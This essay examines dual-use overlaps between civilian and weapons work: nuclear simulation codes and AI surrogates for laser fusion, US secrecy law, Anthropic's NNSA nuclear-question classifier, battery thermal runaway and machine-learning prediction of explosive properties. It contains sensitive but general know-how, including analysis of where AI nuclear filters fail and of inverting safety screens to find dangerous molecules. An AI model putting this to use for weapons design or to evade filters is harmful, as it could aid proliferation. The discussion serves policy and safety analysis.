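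A neutron of a given speed is as likely to split a uranium-235 nucleus in a power station as in a bomb. Reactor designers, shielding engineers, fusion researchers and weapons designers can therefore use the same measured probabilities and similar transport methods. The overlap in hydrodynamics involves fewer people but is more sensitive. Weapons designers and laser-fusion researchers both need to know how matter behaves at the pressures inside an imploding capsule, which reactor engineers do not.

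### Why experiments matter as much as the code

A simulation code can solve its equations correctly and still be wrong about the world. The MIT Press Reader's *Virtual Nuclear Weapons Design and the Blur of Reality*, adapted from a book by the sociologist Sherry Turkle, quotes a Los Alamos weapons designer whom she calls Adam Luft. Luft can verify a code by checking that it solves its equations correctly and is consistent with itself. He says validation is harder because the question is "are you solving the right equations?" Answering it requires comparing the code's results with experiments.

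Even a good simulation code can be far wrong, as happened at the National Ignition Facility. Its former director predicted ignition by late 2012, but it came ten years late. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson cites a 2012 Department of Energy report that the laser's shots were releasing less energy than the codes had predicted. The codes belonged to a laboratory with decades of experience and data from nuclear tests, and it found the error only because it had a laser to check them with. A government with the same codes but no laser could have kept believing the predictions.

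Reactor codes are much easier to validate. Operators measure the power and temperature of working reactors every day, and laboratories have shared the results of benchmark experiments for decades.

### Who can get the codes

Secrecy law keeps weapons codes inside the laboratories. For sensitive but unclassified codes, the American government has mostly controlled who receives a copy. For example, Los Alamos wrote MCNP, the best-known Monte Carlo transport code, and a distribution centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory screens applicants before giving them a copy.

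Part 810, a US regulation, covers knowledge related to reactor design. The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015) was the regulation's first comprehensive update since 1986. Anyone under American jurisdiction who helps another country make plutonium or enriched uranium needs the Secretary of Energy's authorisation, even if they share only unclassified information. The department's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the rule covers commercial reactors because they produce plutonium as a by-product. Explaining reactor technology to a Chinese citizen who works in the United States counts as exporting it to China. Many transfers to friendly countries have a standing authorisation, but enrichment and reprocessing technology needs specific authorisation for every destination.

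The rule exempts published information and the results of fundamental research, and it excludes fusion reactors as such. In one of the department's examples, a university models a new reactor design with a foreign company. The work is exempt if the university will publish everything, but it is subject to the rule if the company can hold back results as trade secrets, even if the calculations are identical. The department also warns that unpublished analysis of public information may be controlled. An AI's private answer to a foreign reactor engineer could easily count as such analysis.

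Open-source codes have weakened control over copies. A group at MIT began writing OpenMC, a Monte Carlo transport code, in 2011, and anyone can download it without applying to a distribution centre. MULTI-IFE, a code for inertial fusion, is also open-source. Someone refused a copy of MCNP may still go without a well-tested tool and its support, but can get the method elsewhere. The open codes lack the weapons laboratories' classified data, including the records of nuclear tests, so keeping those records secret now gives more protection than restricting the equations.

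### How a surrogate model learns

A surrogate model is a fast machine-learning model trained to imitate a slow physics simulation. Researchers first choose which inputs may vary, such as the thickness of a layer, and over what range. They run the code on thousands of combinations and save the results. A neural network then tries to predict each result from its inputs, and a training program adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make this average error as small as possible:

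L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖S_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ stands for the inputs of simulation i, yᵢ for the code's result and S_θ(xᵢ) for the prediction of a network with weights θ. Researchers finally test the network on simulations they did not use to train it.

In *Co4ICF* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built a dataset of about 90,000 runs of the simulation code MULTI-IFE to train and test a neural-network surrogate for laser fusion. The laser pulses included 701 from real experiments, and the rest were synthetic variations. The group also added a penalty to the training error when the network's predictions exceeded approximate conservation limits on mass, momentum or energy. This improved predictions for unusual pulses but made some predictions for familiar ones slightly worse. On a small computer, 1,000 MULTI-IFE runs took 320 seconds and 1,000 surrogate predictions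 took less than 5.

A surrogate is reliable only near its training examples. When researchers use one to look for better designs, the search program moves towards designs the surrogate rates highly, including those it overrates. When Zhao and colleagues left the surrogate unchanged during a long search, its error grew and eventually spiked. They kept the error within bounds by periodically running the real code on some of the search program's latest proposals and retraining the surrogate on the results.

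### AI and fusion targets

American weapons laboratories have gone further and let AI run the simulations as well. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Fernández-Godino et al., 2025) describes a group of language-model agents connected to a Livermore physics code. A researcher states a goal in plain English. One agent plans the work, others set up the simulations and manage the jobs on a supercomputer, and another analyses the results and can train a surrogate. Training a surrogate takes about 3,000 simulations, after which it produces results in microseconds, compared with about five minutes for the code. In one demonstration, an agent used the surrogate's plots to propose 20 capsule designs at a time and revise its choices. By the ninth round, all 20 designs were past the calculated threshold for ignition.

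Nobody built these capsules, and Shachar and colleagues say that moving to real experiments would require calibrating the system against measurements, estimating its uncertainty and validating its predictions. They credit machine-learning emulators with contributing to the National Ignition Facility's success, but researchers there could compare predictions with actual shots.

Zhao and colleagues used their surrogate to design laser pulses for a single fixed capsule. With periodic retraining, their best pulse produced 146 percent of the yield of a baseline pulse in the one-dimensional version of MULTI-IFE. The same pulse produced 247 percent of the baseline in the two-dimensional version, which was not used in training. A frozen surrogate given the same number of extra simulations, chosen without regard to where the search was heading, reached 175 percent. These results are good evidence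 that the retraining method works, but much weaker evidence about fusion, because the improvement in yield was about 50 percent in one version of the code and about 150 percent in the other. Neither version captures the uneven three-dimensional instabilities that spoil real implosions.

Only Zhang, Gopalaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition-Guided Diffusion Language Models for Inertial Confinement Fusion Prediction*, compared an AI's predictions with real shots. They adapted a diffusion language model, which fills in a blank answer over many passes instead of writing from left to right as ordinary language models do. Given the laser pulse and the capsule's dimensions, the model predicts how many neutrons the capsule emits from moment to moment. They trained it on 40,000 simulations and then on 182 real shots. Its error in the total yield averaged 18.6 percent on new simulations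 and 35.2 percent on 50 real shots it had not seen.

The best of seven rival models had an error of 141 percent on the real shots, but all seven were general-purpose forecasting models. An ordinary language model given the same training had an error of 39 percent, nearly as low as the diffusion model's, so most of the improvement in yield prediction seems to come from the training method. The group also predicted the results of six new shots before they took place and reports close agreement. That is a better test than a simulation, but six shots are few, and all the experimental data came from one facility and one kind of measurement.

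### What the weights contain

A surrogate's weights hold a compressed version of the simulation code's answers over the range of the training examples, but not the source code itself. Someone who copied the weights could not read off the equations or use the model on a very different problem. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the simulations and trained only on real shots, the yield error rose from 35 to 142 percent, so most of what made the model useful had come from the code.

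A surrogate trained on a controlled code could therefore give people answers that they would not have had permission to calculate. If the laboratory had adjusted the code to agree with secret tests, the answers would reflect those tests too, and a recipient could query the surrogate as often as they liked. It seems sensible to treat the weights like the full set of simulation results used to train them, so a laboratory willing to publish those results could also publish the surrogate. Part 810 partly supports this approach, since its exemption for published information would presumably cover published weights, while private weights might count as unpublished analysis. But publication is poor evidence that the weights are safe if the publisher did not first consider what the simulation results reveal.

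Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that methods for improving implosions could in principle serve weapons, and they advise anyone who adapts their work to follow export-control and nonproliferation rules. They also released their code and data publicly. For Americans, Part 810 would place few limits on using published fusion material, so the rules they refer to may not apply. The release probably still contributes little to weapons, because the underlying physics code was already public, the results are unvalidated, and the search covered only laser pulses for one capsule. The retraining method, a general idea about optimisation, is the part most likely to be useful elsewhere.

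The statement by Zhang and colleagues is more confident. They accept that surrogates could make high-yield implosions easier to design for military purposes, but claim, without citing a measurement, that their model "does not measurably accelerate" such work beyond what existing tools allow. Two of their reasons, that the model runs quickly and needs little computing, would make it more useful to a weapons designer. The third, the small number of real shots, is a better reason because it limits what the model could have learned. They also did not compare the model with existing specialised fusion surrogates. Elsewhere in the paper they write that the model can "reliably guide experimental design", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it makes no measurable difference. Their conclusion may still be right, because a model fitted to small capsules at one laser would have to extrapolate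 very far to apply to a weapon.

### What simulation sustained after testing ended

The United States carried out its last nuclear test on 23 September 1992. Its weapons laboratories have since worked without tests, which Martz (2014), in an account from Los Alamos, calls their designers' most important tool. The laboratories had long insisted that they could not vouch for ageing warheads without testing. In May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, made the laboratory directors argue the point with physicists who favoured a test ban. By Gusterson's account, the meeting went badly for the directors. On the second day, one of them offered to keep the warheads reliable without tests if the laboratories' funding stayed the same.

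The resulting programme, called stockpile stewardship, began at $4.5 billion a year and grew to more than $8 billion. It paid for supercomputers, the National Ignition Facility, X-ray machines that photograph implosions, and underground plutonium experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Its record is therefore evidence about simulation combined with experiments and experienced people, and only weak evidence about simulation alone. The National Academies describe experiments as essential for confidence in the simulations. Managers told Gusterson that the warheads' reliability ultimately depends on the scientists' judgement.

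That judgement has become harder to acquire. *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns* (Gusterson, 2005) describes three generations of weapons scientists, the last working in a "virtual" period. As testing disappeared, training became longer and more formal, the laboratories wrote down more of their knowledge, and individual contributions became more anonymous. Gusterson calls this involution, in which a field withers or turns inward when its growth is cut off. His account supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim that weapons knowledge depends on practice, though the laboratories lost only part of their practice.

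Recording knowledge also makes it easier to copy. When Seymour Sack, a celebrated Livermore designer, prepared to retire in 2005, colleagues worried about important things he had never recorded, and the laboratory set out to videotape him and other departing staff. Such recordings help a laboratory keep its knowledge when people retire, but they would also be good training material for an AI.

Senior designers told Turkle that young colleagues immersed in simulation were like drunk drivers, who think they are doing fine while their judgement fails. One complained that the younger generation had taken other people's code without understanding every piece of it. Older experts often say such things about their successors, and Turkle found that opinion did not divide neatly by age, as some young scientists at Los Alamos were critical of its virtual-reality displays. The complaint about not understanding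 code applies more strongly to AI surrogates, because a user who wants to know why one gave a certain answer has no equations to inspect.

Zimmerman and Dorn were more optimistic in *Computer Simulation and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*. They expected advanced computing, major experimental facilities and records of more than 1,000 tests to let the United States maintain its warheads indefinitely. They thought designers could even introduce new weapons, as long as the concepts resembled ones that tests had proven. Scheber (2025), who wants new warhead programmes, complains that American developers are "overly dependent on computer simulation" and need more experiments to develop their judgement. He and the optimists disagree about how well the laboratories are doing, but they all treat experimental data as the limit on what a designer can trust. Zhao and colleagues' frozen surrogate similarly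 failed when its search moved beyond its training examples.

A country with no test records cannot have this kind of confidence. It may not need it, because a simple design tolerates more error, and most nuclear powers' first tests seem to have worked. Better simulation therefore matters most for refined warheads, and so for countries that already have nuclear weapons.

### Which answers can stand apart

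Reactor safety is the clearest case in which an AI could share simulation results without helping weapons designers. An operator might ask whether the core would stay cool if the pumps failed, or which valve is most likely to cause an accident. The answers depend on conditions that ordinary instruments can measure, and they don't help anyone obtain fissile material. Part 810 already lets American experts teach risk assessment to the operators of an inspected reactor in countries without a standing authorisation. The experts must give 45 days' notice and obtain approval, and they may not teach design principles or explain how to redesign the plant.

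An engineer who asks how thick a hospital's concrete shielding should be learns only the thickness. The general particle transport code used to find it can also calculate whether an assembly of fissile material would sustain a chain reaction. Giving the result therefore reveals less than writing a new code would, though another general code would add little because OpenMC is already freely available.

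A reactor-core calculation that predicts a reactor's power also predicts how much plutonium its fuel will contain. Inspectors need that figure, and so would a government planning to divert the plutonium. Most such calculations are routine, but anyone answering questions about them should be wary of a request to optimise the plutonium produced.

Predictions about high-yield implosions, or about matter under extreme pressure, are hard to separate from weapons work. A fusion company and a weapons laboratory may need the same prediction, so improving it for one improves it for the other. If a superintelligent question-answering AI kept forecasting laser shots correctly, governments would have reason to trust its weapons forecasts too, including governments with no test records of their own, because civilian experiments would have partly validated its forecasts. The AI could reduce this risk by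 advising on specific capsules similar to ones laboratories have already fired and withholding any general model of implosions.

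## Nuclear secrecy law and AI filters for nuclear questions

An AI developer that wants to withhold weapons-related answers needs a way to recognise them. American law has defined nuclear secrets since 1946. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced an automatic filter for nuclear questions that it built with NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads.

### Restricted Data

Restricted Data is the legal term for American nuclear secrets. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines it as "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when the government declassifies or removes it. Taken literally, the last part of the definition covers ordinary power reactors, which engineers can discuss freely only because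 the government has declassified most of the subject. Congress also wanted to spread nuclear science, and the act's purpose clause, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, provides for disseminating unclassified information as well as controlling Restricted Data.

Most government information becomes secret when an official classifies it. Under the usual reading of "all data", nuclear weapons information needs no such decision and is "born secret", no matter who creates it or how. Two Princeton researchers, Zhang and Henderson, explain in their post *AI "Born Secret"?* that this would cover even an undergraduate's independent discovery. According to *Restricted Data* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the drafters of the 1946 act added the clause late, after news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada.

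The Department of Energy's regulations only partly fit this reading. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), officials presume that new information within the definition is classified until the department's director of classification has assessed it. But if someone in the United States produces the information privately, without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it, and only in writing. *10 CFR 1045.90* (2018) requires the department to publish a notice of each such decision, though the notice need not give any details. These written decisions would seem unnecessary if private discoveries were secret from birth in every sense.

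The criminal offence is also narrower than the definition of Restricted Data. It covers only people who communicate the data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe that somebody will use the data to do either.

### The Progressive case

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, an American political magazine, sent the Department of Energy an article on how the hydrogen bomb works and asked officials to check its accuracy. The author, freelance writer Howard Morland, said all his information came from unclassified sources. Officials decided that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued to stop publication.

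In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin considered what Morland's article added to public information and sided with the government. He accepted that some of the material was already public, but he found concepts in the article that he could not find in the open literature. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in picking out the relevant facts and asking the right questions, and compared it to the physicist G. I. Taylor's working out the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Warren thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry, but that it could still give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys".

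A statement supporting the magazine, reproduced in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, suggested that many competent scientists could reach the same concept by reasoning from public documents. Warren answered that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb twenty-six years after the first American one. The small number is weak evidence of a well-kept secret, because it could be explained by the need for a large industry, which Warren also stressed.

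The judge relied most on the difference between the two possible mistakes. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe free speech, but later courts could correct that, whereas he feared that wrongly allowing publication could lead to thermonuclear war. He first offered the two sides mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and media representatives with security clearance, led by a lawyer or retired judge. When that failed, he issued a preliminary injunction, which was the first of its kind in American history as far as he knew.

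The injunction lasted about six months. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc* describes how physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the secret in a letter to another senator, and one newspaper printed that letter too. The government dropped the case, an appeals court vacated the injunction, and the article appeared in November 1979. No higher court ruled on whether Congress can make privately discovered information secret from birth.

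### Whether an AI's answer could be Restricted Data

Zhang and Henderson argue that the law could easily apply to AI. If a model explained how to build a nuclear weapon, they see a high chance that its developer would be liable for communicating Restricted Data, even if the model had assembled the explanation from public sources. The government made a similar argument against *The Progressive*, that the danger lay in combining concepts that nobody had disclosed together before.

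How secrecy law applies to a model may depend on who holds its weights. If a company publishes the weights and people can extract nuclear secrets from them, the weights themselves might be "born secret", meaning classified from the moment they exist. If the company keeps the weights private and filters the model's outputs, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret. The government could subpoena a developer to examine its model, or ask a court to block a release.

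The intent requirement might protect developers less than it appears to. Warren inferred the magazine's "reason to believe" largely from the danger of the article. Zhang and Henderson think a court could do the same with an AI company, especially one that had publicly warned of nuclear risks from advanced models. That would be perverse, because the companies that published the frankest risk assessments would face the most legal risk.

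There are reasons to doubt that courts would go this far. The main precedent is a trial court's preliminary ruling, which does not bind other courts, and an appeals court vacated it. Warren's finding also depended on concepts missing from the open literature, so an answer that repeated a textbook would be a different case. And the Secretary of Energy could not personally assess every answer from a chatbot with millions of users.

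Zhang and Henderson question more broadly whether restricting information is the right tool at all. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if ordinary people have models that can do the same, governments may do better to concentrate on later steps toward a weapon, most obviously by controlling fissile material. For now, they want the federal government to publish clear thresholds and a testing process that both small and large developers can use.

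### The Anthropic classifier

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had worked with NNSA since April 2024. A private company could not judge on its own which nuclear information was dangerous, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. NNSA could not simply share its secrets with Anthropic, which did not want to give NNSA its users' conversations.

According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, at a classification level that let them share it with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories much as a spam filter sorts email. The company tested it on artificial prompts instead of real conversations. It generated more than 300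 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and the two sides repeated the process to improve it.

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (August 2025) reported the same result as a miss rate, with 5.2 percent of the harmful conversations classified as benign.

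These figures imply that about 73 percent of the test prompts were harmful, because missed harmful prompts account for all the errors. Real traffic is almost entirely harmless, so the 96 percent figure is a poor guide to accuracy in use. The perfect score on harmless prompts also came from a small sample. If there were about 300 prompts in all, only about 80 were harmless, and with zero mistakes in 80, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4 percent.

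Anthropic then ran the classifier on some of Claude's traffic, where it flagged harmless conversations about nuclear weapons when events in the Middle East were in the news. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as discussion of current events. The classifier also caught some of the company's own testers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and did not know it was running. Anthropic gave no error rate for live use, where the harmful conversations a filter misses are hard to count.

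### Other developers in 2026

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) lists classifiers and the removal of certain information from models as possible safeguards, though it calls the effectiveness of filtering training data an open question. It does not report that any other member has adopted a nuclear classifier.

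The forum drew on workshops held in 2025 with a Vienna research centre on disarmament. It set aside weapon design, which is hard to assess without classified information, and concentrated on the theft of nuclear material and sabotage of nuclear sites. Its experts considered access to material, rather than knowledge, the main obstacle for a malicious actor. The forum therefore suggests that testing the defences of nuclear sites may be more useful than testing AI models. If the experts are right, AI filters that restrict knowledge about weapons address the smaller obstacle.

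AI companies have also been hiring specialists. Mediafax's *Anthropic caută un expert în arme pentru a opri „utilizarea abuzivă catastrofală"*, a Romanian report of a BBC story from March 2026, describes an Anthropic advertisement for an expert in defence against chemical weapons or explosives. The job involved checking the company's safeguards and required knowledge of dirty bombs, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. OpenAI advertised a research post on biological and chemical risks. Some outside experts worried that such work gives AI systems information about weapons, even if the companies tell the systems not to use it.

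### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, considers Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and security theatre. According to the AI Now Institute, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data. If Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, its filter has nothing to protect. A model without secrets would also pass a test for leaks, whether or not its filter worked.

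Public documents can contain the parts of a secret even if nobody has put them together. Morland assembled them from interviews and published material, and the three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment worked out a credible design from a library. A capable enough model might do the same, even if its training data contained no secrets.

That reply depends on how well the model reasons, and Anthropic's account does not include what NNSA's testers got from Claude. Khlaaf may well have been right about the models of 2025, but her objection will be weaker for models that can do more of the physics themselves, and it would hardly apply to a superintelligent one.

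### How many harmless questions a filter would flag

Even a very accurate filter will mostly flag harmless questions if harmful ones are rare. Suppose a service receives a million questions about nuclear technology in a month, 20 of them from people seeking help with a weapon, and its filter catches 95 percent of the harmful questions. These numbers and the false-alarm rates in the table are invented.

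| Harmless questions wrongly flagged | False alarms | Harmful questions caught | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 19 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 19 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 19 | 16% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the filter labels 99 percent of all questions correctly, yet only about one flag in 500 is right. A filter that never flagged anything would be 99.998 percent accurate and useless. The share of flags that are harmful is

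d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b)),

where b is the share of questions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. When b is tiny, lowering f helps far more than raising d. Catching all 20 harmful questions instead of 19 would barely change the last column.

The effect of the false alarms depends on what the company does with flagged conversations. If a flag blocks the answer, 10,000 students and reactor engineers a month lose legitimate help. If a person reviews each flagged conversation for five minutes, the false alarms alone take more than 800 hours a month. A second automatic check like Anthropic's could remove most of the false alarms, but it would also miss some harmful cases. The false alarms would probably affect people who study enrichment or reprocessing most, because their ordinary questions look most like the dangerous ones.

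### Discoveries nobody has classified

A classifier built from NNSA's list can recognise the dangers that NNSA knew about and was willing to describe to a company. It may also catch variations on them by generalising from its examples. It cannot reliably recognise an entirely new route to fissile material, especially if the idea first appears in an answer about optics or chemistry. A superintelligent AI would make this gap much larger, because people would consult it for ideas that nobody had had before.

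The Department of Energy presumes that new information is classified until somebody assesses it. An AI developer could similarly hold back new results in areas close to weapons work until scientists with security clearance had read them. Review would be slow and few people are qualified to do it, so the base-rate problem would return unless the AI could narrow down which results needed checking. The AI would probably be the best judge of that, but the reviewers would then have to trust its judgement.

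Restricting a discovery can also draw attention to it. By suing *The Progressive*, the government showed publicly that it considered Morland's article worth suppressing, and reporters and amateur researchers went looking for the same secret. Adding a new danger to NNSA's list would likewise confirm it to everyone who saw the list, so the agency would have the strongest reason to leave out the discoveries a filter most needs to catch.

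## Energetic materials and energy storage

US secrecy law has special rules for nuclear information, while chemists publish much of their work on explosives, fuels and batteries in ordinary journals. All three store chemical energy, but a better battery is not necessarily a step towards a better bomb. Energetic materials, such as explosives and propellants, can release their energy very quickly, and that speed matters more than the amount they store.

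### Energy density and rate of release

Energy density here means the energy stored in each kilogram. The table gives rounded textbook figures.

| Substance | Energy per kg | Source of oxygen | Time to release the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 42 MJ | The air | As long as it takes to mix with air and burn |
| Lithium-ion cell | about 0.8 MJ | None needed in normal use | Minutes to hours |
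| TNT | 2.7 MJ | Its own molecules | About a millionth of a second for a gram |

Petrol stores about fifteen times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, and butter about eleven times as much. Estimates for TNT vary, but even at the 4.2 megajoules per kilogram used to define bomb yields, petrol stores about ten times as much.

Petrol has more energy per kilogram than TNT partly because the figure leaves out the oxygen petrol needs to burn. An engine draws in nearly 15 kilograms of air for each kilogram of petrol, and the mixture holds about 2.7 megajoules per kilogram, the same as TNT. Petrol has to mix with air before it can burn, whereas TNT carries enough oxygen in its own molecules to explode. A shock wave passes through the TNT and sets off each layer in turn. A gram that releases 2,700 joules in a millionth of a second produces 2.7 billion watts during that time, more than the output of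 two large power stations.

Batteries store the least energy of the three. USABC (2025), a battery research consortium of American carmakers, gives more than 220 watt-hours per kilogram (the 0.8 megajoules in the table) as an example target for prototype cells, about twice what laptop batteries held in 2008. It also sets a peak power target of 600 watts per kilogram. Battery designers work hard to keep the two reactive electrodes apart so that the energy leaves through the circuit. Doubling the energy density again would extend a car's range without bringing the cell much closer to an explosive.

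Chemistry also limits how much a better explosive could add. Modern military explosives release roughly one and a half times as much energy as the same mass of TNT, while uranium-235 releases about 20 million times as much if all of it fissions. A country with better explosives would still need fissile material to build a nuclear weapon, so new energetic materials matter mainly for conventional weapons.

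### Thermal runaway

A failing battery can release its energy much faster than its designers intended. In thermal runaway, heat speeds up reactions inside the cell, which produce more heat. According to *Materials design for thermally improved safety in lithium-ion batteries* (2026), thermal runaway usually starts slowly. At about 80 to 110 °C, a protective film on the negative electrode breaks down and the electrode begins to react with the liquid electrolyte. The temperature may rise by less than 0.05 °C a minute, and this stage can last for days. At about 130 °C, the plastic separator melts and the electrodes short-circuit. Above 200 °C, some positive electrodes release oxygen, which reacts with the electrolyte's flammable solvent. The later reactions give off more than 2,000 joules per gram, compared with about 260 in the slow stage.

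By then the cell holds both fuel and oxygen, as an explosive does. But they start out in separate materials, so they react only as fast as they can mix.

Engineers model each of these reactions with a standard law of chemistry, as in *Thermal Runaway Temperature Prediction of Lithium‐Ion Battery Under Extreme High‐Temperature Shock* (2025). A component breaks down at the rate

A · α · exp(−E / RT),

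where α is the fraction that has yet to react, T the absolute temperature, R the gas constant, E the energy barrier to the reaction and A a constant for the material. With an illustrative barrier of 100 kilojoules per mole, warming a cell from 80 to 130 °C makes the reaction about seventy times faster. Cooling improves only roughly in proportion to how much hotter the cell is than its surroundings, so beyond some temperature the cell cannot shed heat as fast as it makes it. The same law describes the slow decay of propellants in storage, which can also heat themselves until they catch fire.

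In *A calorimeter for analyzing ejected and non-ejected heat during Li-ion battery thermal runaway*, Willstrand, Pushp and colleagues (2025) forced cells to fail inside an insulated copper block with an exhaust pipe, so they could measure the heat that stayed in the cell separately from the heat that left with gas and particles. In 17 tests, the large cells passed the most heat to the block when they were 75 percent charged. Fully charged cells produced more heat in total but ejected more of it through the vent. A designer who tested only full cells could therefore underestimate how much heat a failing cell passes to neighboring cells, although a full cell heats up faster at first. One failing cell can set off the next and spread the failure through a whole pack.

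In earlier sealed-chamber tests, small battery cells gave off 1.6 to 2.8 times their stored electrical energy as heat, with the lower multiples for full cells. At 220 watt-hours per kilogram, a full cell would release about half as much heat as the same mass of TNT. If the escaping gas burns in air, the total can be five to ten times higher, well above that of TNT. Yet a 2.1-kilogram cell took about 30 seconds to release its gas, so the usual result is a fierce fire. The gas can explode if it collects in a closed room and mixes with air before igniting, which is why battery installations need ventilation.

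Battery safety researchers have to know which materials release energy quickly, and these vary by cell type. *Thermal Safety Frontiers in Electrochemical Energy Storage* (2026), a review, reports that lithium-metal cells, a promising way to store more energy, can start heating themselves at about 77 °C. Very little of this would help anyone make an explosive, because thermal runaway takes seconds or longer and the remedies, such as tougher separators, better cooling and electrodes that retain their oxygen, all slow the release.

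### Predicting the properties of energetic materials

The overlap is greater in the software that predicts how a substance will behave. Experiments on energetic materials are expensive and dangerous, and *Machine-learning-driven QSPR models for energetic molecules* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for predicting properties by computer. Researchers describe each molecule by numbers calculated from its structure, such as how many atoms of each element it contains. A model learns how those numbers relate to a measured property and then estimates the property for untested molecules. Surrogate models learn from simulations in much the same way, but these models learn mostly from experiments, and few experiments are available.

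According to *Machine Learning Densities, Detonation Velocities, and Formation Enthalpies of Energetic Materials* (2025), detonation measurements exist for only a few hundred molecules. In *Applying machine learning techniques to predict the properties of energetic materials* (2018), Elton, Boukouvalas and colleagues used only 109 molecules for a proof of concept, and their prediction errors fell when they added about 300 more.

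The most recent benchmark is *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (Glomsrud, Bynke and colleagues, 2026). The team predicted the impact needed to set a substance off, its decomposition temperature and its crystal density. In each round they hid the values for a tenth of the compounds, gave the model the rest and compared its predictions with the hidden values. The table gives the share of the variation between compounds that each model explained, where 1 would be perfect.

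| Property | Compounds | Best earlier model | New model | Typical error of new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact sensitivity | 516 | 0.63 | 0.69 | A factor of nearly 2 |
| Decomposition temperature | 565 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 49 °C |
| Crystal density | 12,792 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.03 g/cm³ |

Five well-known explosives account for more than half of the 1,533 impact measurements, so the data are less varied than the total suggests. The density result is excellent, but it applies mostly to ordinary organic crystals, because only about 9 percent of the compounds in the density data contain the chemical groups typical of energetic materials.

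A typical error of 49 °C also makes the prediction for any one compound very uncertain. If the errors are normally distributed, about one in six compounds predicted to decompose at 200 °C would decompose below about 150 °C.

Screening means running such a model over a long list of hypothetical molecules and keeping the best few for slower calculations or experiments. The model's errors matter more here than its average error suggests, because the molecules it overrates collect at the top of the list. Laser-fusion researchers could correct the same fault in their surrogate by rerunning the original code, but a chemist has to make the compound.

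Making a predicted molecule can be the hardest part. It may have no known synthesis, fall apart at room temperature, or be too dangerous to handle in useful amounts. A model that predicts density doesn't help with any of these problems. Automated laboratories may narrow the gap between prediction and synthesis, but for now it remains a barrier, especially for anyone without a specialist laboratory.

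### What the two fields share

Chemists who study explosives rely heavily on data from other chemists. Glomsrud and colleagues took their density data from a public database of crystal structures. *Force field-inspired transformer network assisted crystal density prediction for energetic materials* (2023) used training data from a different general collection, with more than 1.1 million structures, because the explosives datasets were too small. Chemists working on medicines, dyes and battery materials contribute to such databases, so their work also improves predictions about explosives.

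More data about ordinary molecules help predict the density of energetic materials, since every crystal has a density, but are much less help with sensitivity to impact. According to the abstract of a 2022 conference talk, *On the application of machine learning techniques to energetic materials*, many energetic compounds differ strongly in structure from the molecules in popular databases, and measured properties can vary with the apparatus.

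TabPFN, the model in the 2026 benchmark, is a more awkward kind of shared tool because it is a general program for making predictions from tables. Its developers trained it on artificial tables that contained no chemistry. When Glomsrud and colleagues gave it the measurements, it beat the specialised models, usually within seconds. Removing information about explosives from its training data would have made no difference, because there was none. The table of measurements, which was already public, mattered more than the model, much as records of nuclear tests matter more than the equations in a weapons code.

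### Running a safety filter in reverse

A battery company searching by computer for a new electrolyte, the liquid that carries charge between the electrodes, would sensibly discard any candidate likely to decompose violently. But a program that can rank molecules by this danger can also be used to find the most dangerous ones. Elton and colleagues were already interested in using prediction to screen for new energetic molecules.

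The objection is mathematically correct, but a filter and a search need different levels of accuracy. The company can reject ten harmless liquids for each dangerous one because it has plenty of other candidates. Someone looking for an exceptional explosive needs the few highest predictions to be right, and those are the least reliable.

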